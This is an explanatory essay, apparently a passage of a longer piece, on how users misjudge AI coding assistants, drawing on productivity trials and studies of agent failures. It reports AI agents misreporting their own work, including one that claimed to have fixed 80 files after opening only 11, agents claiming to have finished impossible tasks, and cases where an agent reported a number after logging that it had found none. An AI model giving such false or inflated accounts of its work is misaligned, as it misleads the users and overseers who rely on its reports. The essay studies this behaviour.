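Even someone who has seen the outcome may not know whether an assistant helped, because they can't see how the same task would have gone without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a METR trial of 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

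Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. Before the trial, the programmers' forecasts implied that it would take 76 minutes with AI. After the trial, they believed it had taken 80. The measured average was 119. Even after finishing the work and seeing how it had turned out, they believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Each programmer did some tasks with AI and others without, but never the same task both ways.

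The 19% slowdown applies to programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used AI tools from early 2025. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI tools are useless elsewhere or that later tools wouldn't help the same programmers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the trial's results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and declined to take part. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in working time, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, both include zero.

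The true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. METR thinks AI likely speeds up programmers more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

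The first trial therefore shows that people can misjudge the benefit of AI by a wide margin, but not that programmers who feel faster today are wrong.

Surveys don't settle the matter, since they measure the same beliefs. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the difference may come from low-value work that AI makes easy, such as producing unnecessarily elaborate charts. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

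A worker rating an AI tool may also leave out the extra work it creates for other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the companies' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was review, where colleagues took longer, commented more and sent back a larger share of the changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software released. A programmer who rates an agent at the end of the day doesn't yet know how long his colleagues will spend reviewing its code.

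### How users discover gaps in practice

Records of everyday work show how people notice that an agent hasn't done what they wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. GPT-5.4 searched for places where the programmer objected or corrected the agent. A second pass removed cases that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

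The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38.33% of episodes, misread what the programmer wanted in 26.95%, and inaccurately reported its own work in 22.58%. An episode could have several faults.

One programmer asked an agent to check a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. When the programmer then tried to add an extra IP address, he got an error because the database had no column for it. Evidence of this gap had been available before he tried the feature.

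Some gaps began with an unclear request. Of the episodes in which an agent misread what the programmer wanted, Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% to an underspecified instruction. One programmer asked for "pagination" on a web page, and the agent made the page load more content as the reader scrolled down. The programmer then had to ask how to get to the next page. A clearer request would have prevented this, although the agent could also have asked what the programmer meant.

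The conversations show a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. It corrected itself in 2.99%, and the programmer took over in 5.52%. The other 90.67% may or may not have been resolved, since programmers often move on without saying so once a problem is gone.

The 91.49% is also partly a result of the method. An episode counts only if the programmer objected, so mistakes that an agent fixes before anyone complains don't appear in the data. The figure is good evidence that users do much of the correcting in the episodes they notice, but it doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves overall.

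Gaps that nobody noticed, or that a programmer fixed without comment, are also missing. This can distort comparisons between kinds of fault. Suppose agents make 100 coding errors and 100 false reports, and users notice 80 of the errors but only 10 of the false reports. False reports then make up 11% of complaints, although they are half of all faults.

The same difficulty affects trends. Tang and colleagues found that complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of complaints involving inaccurate reports rose. Agents may have improved more at coding than at reporting, or users may have learned to check reports more carefully. Complaints per message were also lower when programmers used agents through a text-only command line than inside a code editor (0.051 versus 0.132). Command-line agents tend to do longer jobs with less supervision, so the lower rate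 could mean that the agents made fewer mistakes or that programmers noticed fewer of them.

To count the gaps that complaints miss, somebody would have to compare the reports with the logs for a random sample of sessions without complaints. OverclaimBench did something similar with artificial tasks, where researchers could count overclaims whether or not a user would have noticed them.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also looked for conversations that could weaken users' grip on their own beliefs, values or actions, a problem users may not complain about. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. They mainly measured the potential for harm, and found that conversations in which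 harm seemed to have happened were less common.

Someone who leaves such a conversation with a false belief has no reason to rate it badly until something contradicts the belief. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations but posed minimal risk of this kind. A broken program soon produces an error message, but someone who wrongly concludes that a friend is plotting against them may never get such a clear correction.

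### Why agents give false reports

In 48.17% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the conversation. People who study or build AI systems also disagree about what causes inaccurate reports. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) collects several of their explanations. It also includes a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. Claude Code reported that it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11.

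Training may have rewarded the wrong thing. Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to prefer long answers because the answers looked thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be concise. If developers push too hard, models do less than the user asked without disclosing it. Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards working code and signs of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about work that looks successful.

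Liang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that incentives can cause false claims, because they trained the same models with different feedback and compared the results. Chatbots trained on feedback given too early invented product features. The experiment used small models in a sales conversation, so it does not establish that training caused Claude Code to skip 69 files.

Singhal's explanation also covers only part of Russell's case. Pressure to save effort could explain why an agent opens only 11 files, but not why it then claims to have done 80. The same is true of a complaint from April 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, examined nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Anthropic knows what it changed, so its explanation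 deserves some weight, but it also has an interest in giving a harmless one.

Confusion could explain the false claim itself. An agent working through a long list may lose track of what it has opened, just as the browser agent logged itself out and took the login link as proof of success. OpenAI has acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a change to code that didn't exist. Confusion could explain those claims too, but so could training that rewarded claims of success.

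Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, used stronger words, telling Nolan that recent models have "an increased propensity to cheat, lie, and scheme" to achieve a goal. A false report can be a lie only if the agent had information that contradicted it. In some of Guo and colleagues' blocked tasks, the logs show that the agent had this information, because it recorded that it had found no value and then reported a number. Russell's case and the complaints in Tang and colleagues' study don't show what information the agent had, because they compare its report only with what it did or what the user found.

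Bengio also told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, so his account overlaps with Singhal's. Training could produce an agent that gives false reports even when it has the correct information. Evidence of harmful incentives therefore doesn't rule out deception, or vice versa.

Confusion is easier to test for. A researcher could give agents a long list of files and, in half of the runs, show them an accurate count of the files they had opened right before they write the report. If the agents had only lost track, most of the false claims should disappear in those runs. RUIBench ran a similar test with robots, and telling agents which actions had failed reduced false claims of completion only slightly. Those agents still had to judge a physical scene, though, whereas a count of opened files needs no interpretation. The owner can try this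 on her next set of invoices by having the accounting program send the agent a count of the invoices it has opened before it writes its report.
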